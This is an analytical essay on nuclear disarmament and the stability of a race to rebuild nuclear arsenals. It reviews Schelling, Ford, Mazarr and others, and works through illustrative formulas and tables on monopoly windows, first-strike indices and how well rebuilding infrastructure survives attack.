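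In 1966 Schelling wanted disarmament treaties to aim for roughly this result, which he called "rearmament parity". He was unsure that slowing rearmament would help, because a longer race can still be worth winning. But a slower race would make a small head start less important, leave time to negotiate, and make a fast starter less certain of victory. He also wanted a force suited to retaliation to be easier to rebuild than one suited to attack.

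### The comparison with 1914

Critics often illustrate the race with the outbreak of the First World War. Ford uses the Schlieffen Plan, under which Germany had to win its first battles before Russia's larger army was ready. Germany would lose the advantage of being ready first if it waited for Russia to finish mobilising, so one government's decision to mobilise was practically a decision for war.

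Schelling's account of 1914, reproduced at length in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), concentrates on the railways and army reserves, which together could put an army on the frontier in a few days. The steps that prepared a country to defend itself also prepared it to attack, and its neighbours could not tell the difference. Russia had to choose between full mobilisation, which would threaten Germany, and partial mobilisation against Austria only, which would not. But if it chose partial mobilisation and Germany then attacked, Russia could not convert to full mobilisation.

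Much of this would apply to a race to rebuild. A warhead plant produces the same warheads whether its government plans to deter or to attack, and the slower side has a reason to strike first. The leaders would also be inexperienced, because nobody has ever managed a nuclear reconstitution. Schelling quotes the historian Michael Howard on how little the leaders of 1914 understood about the mobilisation systems they relied on.

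The comparison is weaker in other respects. Schelling pointed out that the rush in 1914 depended on geography. If the great powers had all been islands a hundred miles apart, the defender would have had such an advantage that even an aggressor would have preferred the other side to attack first. Mobilising early was valuable because an army that reached the frontier first could do something decisive there. Rebuilding a virtual arsenal early would be valuable in the same way if the first few warheads could destroy the other side's factories, which is the same assumption that changes the game's outcome.

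Rebuilding would also be easier to stop than a railway mobilisation. A plant that stops after making five warheads keeps them and can soon resume production, whereas an army halted halfway through its railway timetable was in chaos and more exposed than before it set out. Delivery systems might be more of a problem. Schelling noted that bombers recalled from a mission return short of fuel and with tired crews, so they are less ready than if they had never taken off. A rebuilding country might have to improvise with aircraft that have the same limits. Schelling imagined a disarmed world in which every airline pilot carried mobilisation instructions in his briefcase.

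A race to rebuild would probably last weeks or months, so diplomats would have more time than they had in 1914. But a lead of a few days would matter more than it did then, when an army that mobilised early still faced an enemy army. A country that rebuilt first might face an enemy with no nuclear weapons.

### Would the winner use its monopoly?

Mazarr did not think the winner would strike. He considered it "highly unlikely" that governments would adopt doctrines that called for firing weapons as they were reassembled. Ford saw no basis for this confidence. He argued that unless the loser's means of rebuilding were completely safe from attack, the winner would have a powerful reason to strike, whatever its doctrine. He also thought it odd to rely on doctrine when many advocates of taking missiles off alert argue that governments might launch on warning of an attack even if their official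 policy is not to.

Mazarr is probably right that nobody would plan to fire each warhead as it came out of the workshop, but the winner of Schelling's race could strike without such a plan. Its leaders would only have to see that they had five weapons while their rival's were half-finished, and decide that they would never have this advantage again. Mazarr's proposal is less exposed to this danger than Schell's because states would keep their disassembled warheads. The advantage would be brief if both sides could reassemble them within days, but it could last for weeks if both had to start with factories.

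History gives Mazarr some support. Schelling listed several wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including Korea, Vietnam and the Falklands, and he attributed this to a powerful taboo. But in none of these wars was the other side about to finish its own bomb. The closest case is the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States did not attack the Soviet programme. This is evidence of restraint, but American officials in 1946 thought other countries were five to twenty years from a bomb, so they felt no pressure to act within a month.

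A different reply is that the monopoly would not be worth much. Alex Bollfrass (2009), a disarmament researcher, argued in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a response to Schelling's essay, that a country cannot dictate terms to the world with a handful of nuclear weapons. He drew on the writer Ward Wilson, who held that destroying cities does not win wars. General Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union took Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when Union forces had surrounded the Confederate armies, and a few nuclear weapons are not very good at defeating armies. Bollfrass added that the great powers would have to believe this before they agreed to disarm, and that they would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. He therefore thought they would be calmer about a rival's rebuilding than Schelling supposed, and would weigh the drawbacks before starting to rebuild themselves.

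This is a good answer to the idea that the winner could simply demand surrender, but not to the idea that it would bomb its rival's factories, because five bombs can destroy five factories without defeating any army. A conventional air raid on a rebuilding country's factories is also the kind of early attack that Schelling feared, and a frightened government might launch one against a neighbour that had done nothing wrong. If the violator were a great power, other countries might not dare to respond. In 1966 Schelling thought that even a world police force with its own nuclear weapons would struggle to make a credible threat against a major country that had openly decided to rearm.

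Bollfrass's point about beliefs depends on those beliefs lasting. Even if the leaders who sign a treaty are convinced that nuclear weapons are useless, their successors may not be thirty years later, in the middle of a war.

Missile defences could reduce the winner's temptation to strike. Schell wanted them to counter a violator's first few weapons, and Keith Payne, an American strategist, argued that they would also help protect the means of rebuilding. But other analysts have worried that a violator with its own defences could stop the small force its rivals managed to rebuild. Defences help most when the country that is behind has them, but no treaty can arrange that in advance.

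### Small numbers and partly rebuilt forces

A short head start matters less when both sides already have large arsenals. Suppose one country gets two weeks ahead of its rival and makes a warhead every day. If both began with 500 warheads, its lead of 514 to 500 hardly matters, but if both began with none, it has 14 warheads and its rival has none.

Kahn reasoned in much the same way about hidden weapons. He argued that governments can correct a violation in time only if its effect is small compared with the existing balance, and no violation is small when no country has nuclear weapons. He concluded that a nuclear balance might be more stable if the arsenals were not extremely small. Schelling cited a 2008 paper on the subject by the political scientist Charles Glaser, "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited", as one of the rare exceptions to the general reluctance to question total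 disarmament as a goal.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned for years to take missiles off alert, thought the danger would pass as the race went on. He expected governments to ready some forces gradually. Those forces, along with inactive weapons that were safe from attack, would act as "ballast" and steady the rest of the process. He also noted that the Soviet Union had apparently raised its nuclear alert level in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing, so further preparations need not alarm anyone.

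Ford called this an astonishing concession. If weapons on alert keep a race under control, it is hard to see why anyone should dismantle them. That is a fair objection to Blair's wider programme, but a weaker one to his description of the race. In that description, the worst time is the beginning, when one side may have a few weapons and the other none. Once both have some that can survive an attack, there is less to gain by striking. But this stabilising effect would be missing at the beginning, when it would be most useful.

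Preparations can go unnoticed. That may be for the best when both sides have thousands of warheads, but in a race to rebuild from zero, a side that starts unnoticed could gain a nuclear monopoly.

### Rearming by agreement

Schelling suggested a way through the dangerous opening phase that he thought "might, just might" work. The rivals could propose an agreement to rearm quickly, with all sides building arsenals just large enough to deter an attack. The inspectors who had been checking that nobody had nuclear weapons would now check that nobody built too many.

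The agreement to rebuild together under inspection adds another option to the game. It might be worth 3 to each side, because they would still lose disarmament but would avoid the worst of the race. That is better than the 2 each would get from racing, but it would not appeal to a government that was sure of winning and expected to score 5. The best time to propose it would be early, while neither side knew who was ahead, and a treaty could make agreement more likely by settling the details in peacetime.

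A plan to rebuild would have to specify what kind of force to build. Schelling imagined an American president presenting a plan for a force that was well protected and good for retaliation but poor for a first strike. He thought other countries would be much less likely to intervene against this plan than against a crash programme of bombs, trained crews and long-range aircraft. But the protected force takes longer to build, so a government in a hurry would be tempted to start with the crash programme.

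### Waltz's objections

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist who believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace since 1945, expected much the same race. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he predicted that sensible governments would cheat on an abolition agreement because others might, and that a state that feared for its existence would set off "a mad scramble to rearm". He also objected to virtual arsenals for reasons that would apply even if nobody raced.

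The most basic objection is that only finished weapons deter. A factory cannot stop another factory from working, and Waltz, whom Ford quotes, called factory deterrence "deterrence one step removed". Schell could answer that the violator would fear the weapons its rivals were going to build. That fear may make it hesitate before it starts building, but once it has started, nothing threatens it until its rivals' weapons are ready.

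Waltz used an old Cold War scenario, the "Hamburg grab", to show what an aggressor could do before its opponents rebuilt their nuclear weapons. The aggressor seizes Hamburg before they can mobilise, and then stops. A few weeks later the victim and its allies have rebuilt their weapons, but they have to threaten nuclear war to get one city back, and the aggressor doubts that they would go through with it. Some experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they had a similar worry, that an aggressor that knew its victim needed six weeks to rebuild could plan a four-week war.

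Live nuclear weapons do not fully solve this problem either. Ford acknowledges that nuclear deterrence is generally weak against small-scale aggression, because the threatened punishment is so much greater than the offence. But an aggressor facing a live arsenal risks nuclear retaliation from the first day.

Waltz also thought that virtual arsenals would do nothing to reassure allies. American officials had worried constantly about whether their promises to defend Europe were believable, even with thousands of warheads behind them. Drell and Jeanloz disagreed. They thought a country unable to rebuild could rely on an alliance with one that could, an arrangement they called "plausible and effective". Ford objected that a protector that resumed production to help one ally in a local crisis might cause several other countries to do the same. The ally would know that its protector had to weigh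 the ally's safety against the return of nuclear arsenals around the world.

Waltz expected that after abolishing nuclear weapons, governments would worry constantly about falling behind in how fast they could rebuild them. They would then compete in workshops, spare parts and drills instead of weapons.

### Many countries at once

The game has two players, but Schelling's disarmed world has the United States, Russia, Israel, China and "half a dozen or a dozen" others, all ready to rebuild. That makes 10 or 16 countries, with 45 or 120 possible pairs of rivals. Each government would have to keep up with its fastest likely enemy, and perhaps with several enemies acting together.

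Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, warned of "wildfire" proliferation, in which governments that saw other countries preparing to rebuild would step up their own preparations and so worry still more governments. A crisis between two countries could then lead countries with no part in it to rebuild. If India restarted its plants because of China, Pakistan would have to respond. Schell thought that the nuclear balance at zero would be simpler than the Cold War balance. Ford found this unlikely, and the number of countries that could be drawn in supports his view.

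The same prospect might make governments hesitate. Peter Wilson, a RAND analyst who had studied virtual abolition, wondered whether an American president who knew that others would follow would restart production for anything short of an extraordinary threat. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, thought that leaders would go to great lengths to avoid noticing a violation. Between the wars, Allied inspectors had ignored evidence that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, when recognising the violations would have forced unwelcome decisions.

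Schelling acknowledged in 1966 that some instability can make people careful, just as passengers behave better in a canoe than in a rowing boat. Fear of a wildfire would probably keep rumours from starting some races. But that fear would restrain cautious governments more than reckless ones, and a violator whose rivals preferred not to investigate would get a longer head start.

### Disarmed competition

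Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) make the political version of the argument in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*. They accept Schelling's description of a nervous world and agree that some nuclear deterrence would survive in it, since the former nuclear powers would still have experts and could obtain the material in an emergency. But they think that under present conditions this arrangement would not be more stable than deterrence with limited arsenals and agreed restraints, and they recommend negotiated limits on real weapons for now.

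One of their reasons is that some countries face threats unrelated to other countries' nuclear weapons. Pakistan fears India's greater economic and military strength, North Korea fears an attack by the United States and South Korea, and Russian leaders fear Western pressure on their government. The United States, with the strongest conventional forces and an ocean on either side, could probably defend its own territory without nuclear weapons. Les Aspin, a former American defence secretary, said that nuclear weapons had once made up for the West's smaller armies in Europe, but that the United States might now become "the equalizee", with weaker countries using nuclear weapons to offset its conventional strength.

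This undermines an assumption in the game. For Pakistan, a world in which everyone waits may not score 4, because India would have the larger army and nothing would offset it. Ford thinks this reveals a basic incoherence in weaponless deterrence. If nuclear weapons only deterred other nuclear weapons, nobody would want to break out of a treaty that had abolished them all. But if they have other uses, a government might want them even though its rivals would then rebuild too. He thinks a rebuilding capacity could still discourage some violators, but would do little to stop a government that feared invasion more than a nuclear standoff.

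Perkovich and colleagues also take up Schelling's question about domestic politics. An American party might campaign on a promise to rebuild nuclear weapons and win. Banning such campaigns would restrict political freedom, but allowing them would give every rival advance warning. About eleven weeks pass between an American presidential election and the inauguration, so a rival that could rebuild in six weeks would have time to finish before the new president took office. Its own hawks would insist that it do so.

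Such fears may be exaggerated, as they concede, but a leader who agreed to disarm would have to risk their career on that being true. They find it very hard to imagine any leader of a nuclear-armed state taking that risk until the major powers have a reliable way to enforce international law against themselves. Bollfrass would reply that abolition could come only after relations had improved, so today's hostility is a poor guide to how states would behave in a disarmed world. He may be right about relations when the treaty is signed, but the treaty would also have to survive the next time they got worse.

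## How does rebuilding speed enter a stability calculation?

The length of the monopoly window in a race to rebuild depends on when each side starts and how fast it works. The formulas and cases below are illustrative, and their figures are invented.

### Warning time and the monopoly window

Suppose side A starts to rebuild at time 0. Side B takes some time, d, to notice, decide and start work of its own. A's lead time is LA and B's is LB, all in months. A then has its first weapon at LA, and B has its first at d + LB. Two quantities follow:

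- Warning time = LA − d. B has this long between starting its own work and facing A's first weapon.
- Monopoly window = d + LB − LA. A has weapons for this long while B has none.

After its first weapon, each side builds p weapons a month. In the cases below, p is 10, though real plants might produce far more or far fewer.

| | Both slow | Both fast | B slower than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead time, LA | 3 months | half a month | 3 months |
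| B's lead time, LB | 3 months | half a month | 5 months |
| B's delay, d | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Warning time | 2 months | none | 2 months |
| Monopoly window | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months |
| A's weapons when B's first is due | about 10 | about 10 | about 30 |
| Weapons at month 16, A to B | 130 to 120 | 155 to 145 | 130 to 100 |

When both sides rebuild slowly, B starts and finishes a month after A. B also has two months of warning before A finishes its first weapon, in which it could protest, propose that both sides rearm by agreement, move its equipment somewhere safer or bomb A's plants. When both rebuild quickly, A is still the only armed side for one month, because B still starts a month late. But A now finishes its first weapon two weeks before B starts.

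Equal slowness therefore gives B time to react, as Schell hoped, but it does nothing by itself to shorten A's monopoly.

Each additional month that A keeps its work hidden takes a month of warning from B and adds a month to A's monopoly. If A hides its work for two more months in the first case, d rises from one month to three, B's warning falls from two months to zero, and A's monopoly grows from one month to three.

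Combining the two formulas gives a monopoly window equal to B's lead time minus its warning time. B avoids this window only if it can rebuild within the warning it gets. American planners faced the same problem on a scale of minutes. Schelling recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that the United States gave up its Atlas and Titan missiles because fuelling them could take longer than a Soviet missile needed to arrive. It turned to the solid-fuelled Minuteman, which crews could launch quickly from a hardened silo, and to missiles hidden on submarines. A country without weapons would have much the same choice between speed and hiding.

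### How a head start fades

If both sides build at the same steady rate, A's lead stays at p times the monopoly window, which is 10 weapons in the first case. But the lead matters less as the totals grow. At month 5 A has 20 weapons to B's 10, or twice as many. At month 16 it has 130 to 120, or about 8 per cent more. When B is the slower side, A stays 30 weapons ahead, and its advantage does not fall to 10 per cent until month 36, when the count is 330 to 300. A force that grew by doubling would instead keep its proportional lead.

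B can also catch up by building faster. At 15 weapons a month, it would match A at month 6 in the first case and at month 12 in the third, both after A's monopoly had ended.

A's production rate matters a great deal during its monopoly. Suppose B's means of rebuilding are spread over 15 sites and A needs one weapon for each. In the first case, A will have only about 10 weapons when B's first is due, so it cannot destroy all the sites in time. If A built one weapon a month instead of 10, its monopoly would last as long, but A could destroy far fewer sites.

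Immele and Wagner reach a similar view by plotting the number of weapons a country has against the number it could build. They find that instability is likely when production capacity is large and the stockpile is small, because a difference in capacity or starting date can then quickly become a large difference in weapons. For the United States and Russia at low numbers, they suggest stockpiles of 50 to 100 weapons or fewer and plants able to make between a few and a few dozen a year. At 36 a year, a month's head start yields three extra weapons, which would hardly matter against a stockpile of 50. They acknowledge that zero weapons is a special case that needs more analysis.

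Governments cannot be expected to relax as the percentages improve, because they look at much besides the warhead count and may believe an adversary has an opening that the count does not show. According to Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson, the United States had 428 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 25 in 1951, and 1,169 to 120 in 1953. The American lead more than doubled, from 403 weapons to 1,049, while the ratio fell from about 17 to one to about 10 to one. Officials in Washington were worried throughout. Many thought a "window of opportunity" was opening for Moscow, whose conventional forces were already stronger, and the CIA estimated in 1950 that Soviet relative strength would peak around 1952.

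### The first-strike index and its blind spot

Cold War analysts had a standard way to measure crisis stability. They compared what each side would suffer if it struck first with what it would suffer if it waited and the other side struck. Glenn Kent, an American general, began the work in the 1970s, and he and David Thaler set out the method in a 1989 RAND report. Canavan (1997) writes out a version for two equal rivals in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*.

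Let F be the number of weapons that a first strike delivers on valuable targets, such as airfields and ports, and S the number that the victim can still deliver in reply. D(n) is the share of those targets that n weapons destroy. Canavan assumes about 1,000 targets and uses D(n) = 1 − e^(−n/1000), so that each extra weapon adds a little less damage than the one before. The two costs are then:

- Cost of striking first = [D(S) + w(1 − D(F))] ÷ (1 + w)
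- Cost of striking second = [D(F) + w(1 − D(S))] ÷ (1 + w)

Each cost combines the damage a government suffers with the damage it wanted to do to its enemy but couldn't. The weight w measures how much the government cares about the second part. It is small for a cautious government and larger for an aggressive one.

The index for one side is the cost of striking first divided by the cost of striking second. A value near 1 means that striking first brings no advantage, and a value well below 1 means that it does. Analysts multiply the two sides' ratios to get a figure for the whole relationship. For rivals with 1,000 vulnerable missiles each, Canavan gets a ratio of about 0.6 if every missile carries three warheads and about 1 if it carries one. The three-warhead ratio is lower because an attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy three.

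The method has never given much support to the idea that having fewer weapons automatically improves stability. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that cutting American and Soviet forces alone would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the method to missile defences and found that nationwide defences would generally reduce stability.

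If neither side has weapons, F and S are both zero, and each side's two costs are equal. The index is then exactly 1, a perfect score, but only because nobody has anything to fire. The index is also 1 if A has rebuilt ten weapons and B has none. A loses nothing by waiting, because B can neither strike first nor retaliate, and B is equally helpless either way, so both ratios are still 1. A's monopoly therefore counts as perfectly stable, even though this is when Schelling expected the winner to strike.

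The formula goes wrong because it counts only existing weapons. A's leaders would worry about the weapons B will have, so a useful index has to include what B could rebuild by some later date. That date still has to be chosen.

If both sides are slow, A might consider bombing B's plants at month 4, just before B's first weapon is due. I am assuming that the attack would stop B's production for six months and that A cares only about damage to itself. While weapon numbers are small, Canavan's formula then reduces to the number of weapons B could retaliate with if A strikes, divided by the number B could use in a first strike if A waits.

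| Date to which A looks ahead | B's weapons if A strikes | B's weapons if A waits | A's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Month 12 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Month 16 | 60 | 120 | 0.5 |
| Month 28 | 180 | 240 | 0.75 |

Both sides' forces are the same in every row. If A's leaders look six months ahead, they appear to lose nothing by attacking. If they look two years ahead, the attack delays B's weapons without removing the danger, and B now has a reason to use them. A's leaders would presumably judge the attack by an early date if they were fighting a war they expected to win by the summer, and by a late one if they expected to live next to B for decades. B has to guess which date they will choose, and counting A's factories would not reveal it.

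How long the repair takes matters as much as the date. The ratio would be 0 at every date if A could keep bombing the plants so that B never finished a weapon, and 1 if the plants were so well protected that bombing made no difference.

### Not knowing who will be first

There seems to be no published formal model of a race to rearm from zero. Immele and Wagner wrote in 2009 that the theory of stability over weeks, months and years was far less developed than the theory of the first strike. Los Alamos and a few government advisers had worked on the longer-term theory between 1998 and 2001 but had not brought it to the same standard.

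The closest model, in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001), is a game in which both sides already have missiles. Each side has 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 that would survive an attack, and can add warheads to the vulnerable ones. If they decide to engage, chance determines which side gets the opportunity to strike first. That side can strike or pass the opportunity to the other.

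With up to about three and a half warheads on each vulnerable missile, both sides prefer to do nothing. Above that number, whichever side gets the chance strikes, largely because it knows the other would strike if it didn't. With five warheads per missile, the cost is 0.33 for the side that strikes first, 0.74 for the side that strikes second and 0.38 for a side that stays out.

A side certain of striking first would therefore build up and attack, since 0.33 is less than 0.38. But if its chances of striking first are even, its expected cost is about 0.54, the average of 0.33 and 0.74, and it would do better not to build up. It would have to be more than 88 per cent sure of striking first for building up to be the better choice. Uncertainty about who will strike first therefore keeps both sides from building up.

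This suggests that two countries with similar lead times might both be discouraged from starting a race to rebuild, since neither could be sure of finishing first. Canavan did not model such a race. If everyone knew that country A needed two weeks and country B needed five months, A would have no such doubt. The uncertainty would also end once a race was under way and A had a finished weapon, so it would do little to protect B at that point.

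Canavan found two reasons to be less hopeful about small forces. The first is that as forces shrink, the penalty for striking second falls sharply while the penalty for striking first stays much the same, so the fear of being second becomes a weaker restraint. He adds that this assumes governments want to do as much damage with small forces as with large ones, which they may not. The second reason is the presence of a third, weaker country. A strong country can attack it with a small fraction of its weapons, and the weak one may feel that it has to strike first. In a race among a dozen countries, each early finisher would for a time be the strong country, and nearly all the others would be weak.

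### Unequal reaction times

Mazarr, whom Ford quotes, thought differences in reaction time were perhaps "the most serious challenge to be overcome" by virtual arsenals. He wanted to ensure that no state could rearm before the others and gain enormous leverage from its first few nuclear weapons.

Ford gives several reasons to expect large differences in how fast countries could rebuild. Some old warhead designs would be easier to return to service than others. Russia still remanufactures its warheads, while the United States built its own once and has since focused on monitoring and maintaining them. Russia can therefore probably make many more plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, each year than the United States can. A country also needs aircraft or missiles, trained crews, and a way to send them orders. If any of these takes four months to restore, the country will not have a usable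 weapon before then, even if it can rebuild a warhead in three weeks.

Politics can also delay rebuilding. Mazarr feared that dictatorships would have an advantage over democracies, where a legislature or a pressure group might obstruct rebuilding during a crisis. Some American weapons experts told Ford that environmental and safety rules might make it illegal to resume underground nuclear tests anywhere in the country, though a president could perhaps waive the rules. In the formula for the monopoly window, a month of parliamentary debate adds a month to d and a month of extra factory work adds a month to LB, so either extends A's monopoly by a month.

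The supposed advantage of dictatorships is far from certain. The United States, a democracy, built the bomb first, ahead of Germany and the Soviet Union. But it had already decided to make the effort, and Mazarr worries about how long a democracy would take to decide. A government can measure the lead time by rehearsing the factory work. The delay in deciding is probably harder to estimate, because a government can't rehearse believing ambiguous evidence that a major power has broken a treaty.

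### A contest in speed

Waltz expected disarmed governments to compete over how fast they could rebuild. Ford (2011), in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, calls this contest a "racing race", and it could go on for decades in a world with no nuclear weapons.

The formulas show why it would be hard to stay out of such a contest. If both sides start with a lead time of three months and A modernises its plants to cut its own to half a month, A's monopoly window grows from one month to three and a half, and B loses its warning. B then has a strong reason to modernise too. Once it does, the window returns to one month, but neither side will get any warning if the other breaks out. Both have spent a great deal of money to move from the first column of the opening table to the second.

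Governments could shorten their lead times in several ways. Ford expects them to favour warheads designed for fast assembly, even before they disarm. Mazarr suggested that modular warheads, whose nuclear material is easier to remove, might be an advantage in a race to rebuild. A country could also make components in advance and store them. The American weapons complex did something like this in the mid-1990s, when it stockpiled neutron generators and other non-nuclear parts to cover the period between closing some plants and opening smaller replacements. Such stocks would make cheating easier, because the parts are small enough to store almost anywhere.

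The best weapon may not be the fastest to make. Herman Kahn's example was the turret of the M-60 tank. A turret cast in one piece was better, but only a few foundries could make it, while almost any foundry could help produce a slightly worse turret made of several parts. Kahn also recommended doing research before a crisis, as Germany had between the wars, so that production could begin at once, and drafting the orders to start and stop a mobilisation in advance. A disarmed country that followed this advice would be funding weapons design indefinitely.

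Countries without the money for new designs might look for shortcuts. Ford worries about improvised weapons that would be unsafe to handle, and Bruce Blair thought that crews with no recent experience of fitting warheads to missiles would make more mistakes. Regular drills would help prevent such mistakes and shorten the lead time. But a drill looks much like actual rebuilding, so a rival watching one during a tense week would have to decide whether to start rebuilding too. After ten false alarms, its delay in responding to real rebuilding might be too long.

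### Could a treaty equalise lead times?

A treaty that gave every country the same lead time would have a limited effect, because changing the lead times does not change the sum of two rivals' monopoly windows. If A and B have lead times LA and LB, and each would take the same time, d, to respond to the other, A's monopoly window is d + LB − LA if it breaks out first. B's is d + LA − LB if it breaks out first. The lead times cancel when the two windows are added, leaving 2d.

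With a delay of one month, the two windows always add up to two months. If both lead times are three months, each side would have a one-month monopoly if it moved first. If A needs three months and B needs five, A's window is three months and B's is minus one, so A would finish a month ahead of B even if B started first. A treaty on lead times can divide the danger evenly between the two countries, but reducing the total requires quicker detection and response.

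An even division would still be worth having, because no country could then expect a three-month monopoly, but Ford considers it "essentially impossible" in practice. Governments would have to compare warhead designs, which are among their most closely guarded secrets, and the military procedures for using them. They would also start with different old weapons, skills and budgets. Several analysts thought a treaty would also have to control cruise missiles and small space launchers, because a country with plenty of them could deliver its new warheads sooner. Ford adds that the treaty might even have to cover conventional missiles and bombers that can hit a rival's plants from a distance, since damaging those plants would change the rival's lead time.

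The numbers would also change over time. Kahn pointed out that a single experiment may be enough to give one side a technical lead. Suppose the treaty sets all lead times at three months and A secretly finds a way to finish in two. A's monopoly window doubles from one month to two and B's warning time halves, while both countries appear to comply with the treaty.

Inspectors could not measure lead times precisely, and Immele and Wagner argue that cautious rivals will assume a country has every capacity that inspection cannot exclude. If inspectors cannot tell a two-month capability from a three-month one, the country's rival will plan for two months, and the country will get no credit for stopping at three. Limits on special weapons plants also mean little over periods long enough for a country to build new ones from its ordinary industry. Restraint is therefore useful only for capacity that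 is large enough for inspectors to see and too large to replace quickly.

*Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher, 2017) draws a useful comparison with economics. The Harrod-Domar growth model of the 1940s assumed a fixed ratio between capital and labour, and its economy fell into stagnation unless everything grew at the same rate. Real economies are more stable because people adjust in ways that bring them back towards balance. Reppy and Kelleher want the same quality in any transition to very low numbers of nuclear weapons. Equal lead times lack it, because when one country gets ahead, the natural response is for the others to speed up, which restores equality but leaves everyone with less warning.

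Ford is probably right that exact equality is out of reach, but it may also be unnecessary. A one-month monopoly is dangerous only if a month is long enough to build the weapons needed for a decisive attack. Governments could agree to keep their production rates low. An inspector can judge a production rate from the size of a plant more easily than he can judge a lead time. Governments could also agree in advance on what evidence of a violation would allow the others to start rebuilding, so that they lost less time to arguing. Immele and Wagner see a reason for each government to limit its own rebuilding speed, because this may persuade its rivals to do the same and so become less of a threat.

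None of these measures would remove the window. How short it has to be depends on the target. A country with one exposed plant could lose everything in the first hour of its rival's monopoly, while one whose plants could survive an attack might hold out for a month.

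## Can the means of rebuilding be both protected and inspected?

Schell thought the most important question about a world without nuclear weapons was whether any country could defeat or blackmail a rival by rearming suddenly or in secret, or by a conventional attack. He concluded that a country's capacity to rebuild its nuclear weapons must be able to survive any first strike. Ford found that nearly everyone who has studied virtual arsenals agrees. It is much harder to say how a country could meet this condition, especially under a treaty that lets its rivals inspect what it has kept.

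### Disabling points

During the Cold War the United States protected its Minuteman missiles by spreading them out, so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. Schelling worried that taking weapons apart would spread them out in a "perverse" way, by giving an enemy several "disabling points" for each weapon. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, an attacker can disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport that would bring them together. Storing many warheads in one place makes this worse, because a single strike could disable many missiles. Saboteurs might be able to do the same if only a few roads lead out of the store.

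Ford's example is a missile submarine. When it is on patrol with armed missiles, an enemy can eliminate a missile only by destroying it or the submarine, and both are very difficult. If the submarine is instead out of service at a pier, with its missiles in storage and its warheads in pieces somewhere else, technicians have to assemble the warheads, make the missiles work again and join the two. The crew then has to load the submarine, leave port and reach its patrol area, and its commanders need a way to send it orders. An enemy can choose whichever of these steps is easiest to stop.

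Gill's plan for Britain would avoid much of this problem, because the dismantled warheads would go to sea with the missiles. A country with only factories could not do this, and existing weapons plants are a poor starting point because governments close spare plants that look wasteful in peacetime. Ford noted in 2011 that Britain and France had each concentrated their weapons work in a single facility, while the United States had spent two decades moving its own into fewer places. Losing almost any one of the remaining American plants would stop the whole system from working, and none of them could withstand a serious attack.

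### Chains and substitutes

Suppose that rebuilding depends on six links: warhead storage, assembly, missiles, transport, a port and a command system. Each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, but the force is useless unless all six survive. The chance of that is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

By contrast, a state with fifty finished weapons in separate hiding places could retaliate with any one of them. If each has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of losing all fifty is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. At least one therefore survives 99.5 per cent of the time, and on average five do.

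A country could also make its chain sturdier by building a second copy of each link.

| Arrangement | What has to survive | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Six links, one copy of each | All six | 53% |
| Two separate chains of six | All of one chain | 78% |
| Two copies of each link, in any combination | One copy of each | 94% |
| Fifty substitutes | Any one | 99.5% |

The second and third arrangements have the same twelve sites. The third does better because a surviving assembly hall can work with any surviving store and port, but this requires transport between all the sites and interchangeable parts.

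These figures assume that each site survives or fails independently of the others, which may make the fifty substitutes look safer than they are. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy has a list of every hiding place and can destroy them all, the chance that at least one weapon survives falls from 99.5 to about 80 per cent. A chain would be more likely to work if its links tended to survive or fail together, and if they always did, it would work 90 per cent of the time. But an attacker will look for the weakest link. If the port has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving, the whole chain has a 12 per cent chance, even if each of the other five links has a 90 per cent chance.

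A broken link can sometimes be repaired. Engineers might clear a blocked road in days, while building a new plutonium plant could take years. An attacker that wanted to prolong its monopoly would therefore look for the link that takes longest to repair, probably a specialised factory.

### Tunnels

Drell and Jeanloz, whom Ford quotes, think a country could protect its rebuilding capacity underground. Tunnelling technology is widely available and works well, so the capacity could be "hardened, buried, and distributed" in deep bunkers that would resist conventional and even nuclear attack.

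Digging gives better protection than building on the surface. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, judged that conventional weapons could already destroy virtually any fixed surface target that an attacker could identify. Thick concrete near the surface is not enough, and digging down into rock is often cheaper. The Arms Control Association cites an American nuclear policy review that counted more than 70 countries with underground military facilities, some of them about 1,000 feet deep. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) that hundreds of facilities had cover equivalent to 20 to 100 metres of concrete.

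Ford replies that a country has to protect the whole process, not just the parts. In his 2011 remarks, he said a surviving factory is no use if it is "entombed" and cannot get its weapons to missiles or aircraft. In the six-link example, suppose tunnels made storage, assembly and the missiles certain to survive, but left transport, the port and command with a 90 per cent chance each. The chain would then work 73 per cent of the time, up from 53, but a rival might still be tempted by a better than one-in-four chance of stopping its opponent from rearming. Bruce Blair thought it very difficult to keep a command system working through a large nuclear attack, even with live weapons.

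Ford does not rule out a survivable system, but he expects it to require new infrastructure and enormous, sustained spending. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes American and Russian complexes that cost billions of dollars to maintain, with miles of tunnels under hundreds of feet of earth and rock. These complexes shelter officials, who need much less equipment than a weapons industry does.

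Ford suggests that the expense might keep some countries out of a "wildfire" of rearmament, if only a few rich ones could afford a well-protected rebuilding capacity. But any capacity that poorer countries had kept would be exposed, which would give them more reason to start rebuilding early in a crisis. The arrangement would also be even less equal than the current one, which many non-nuclear countries already dislike.

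### Helping inspectors without helping attackers

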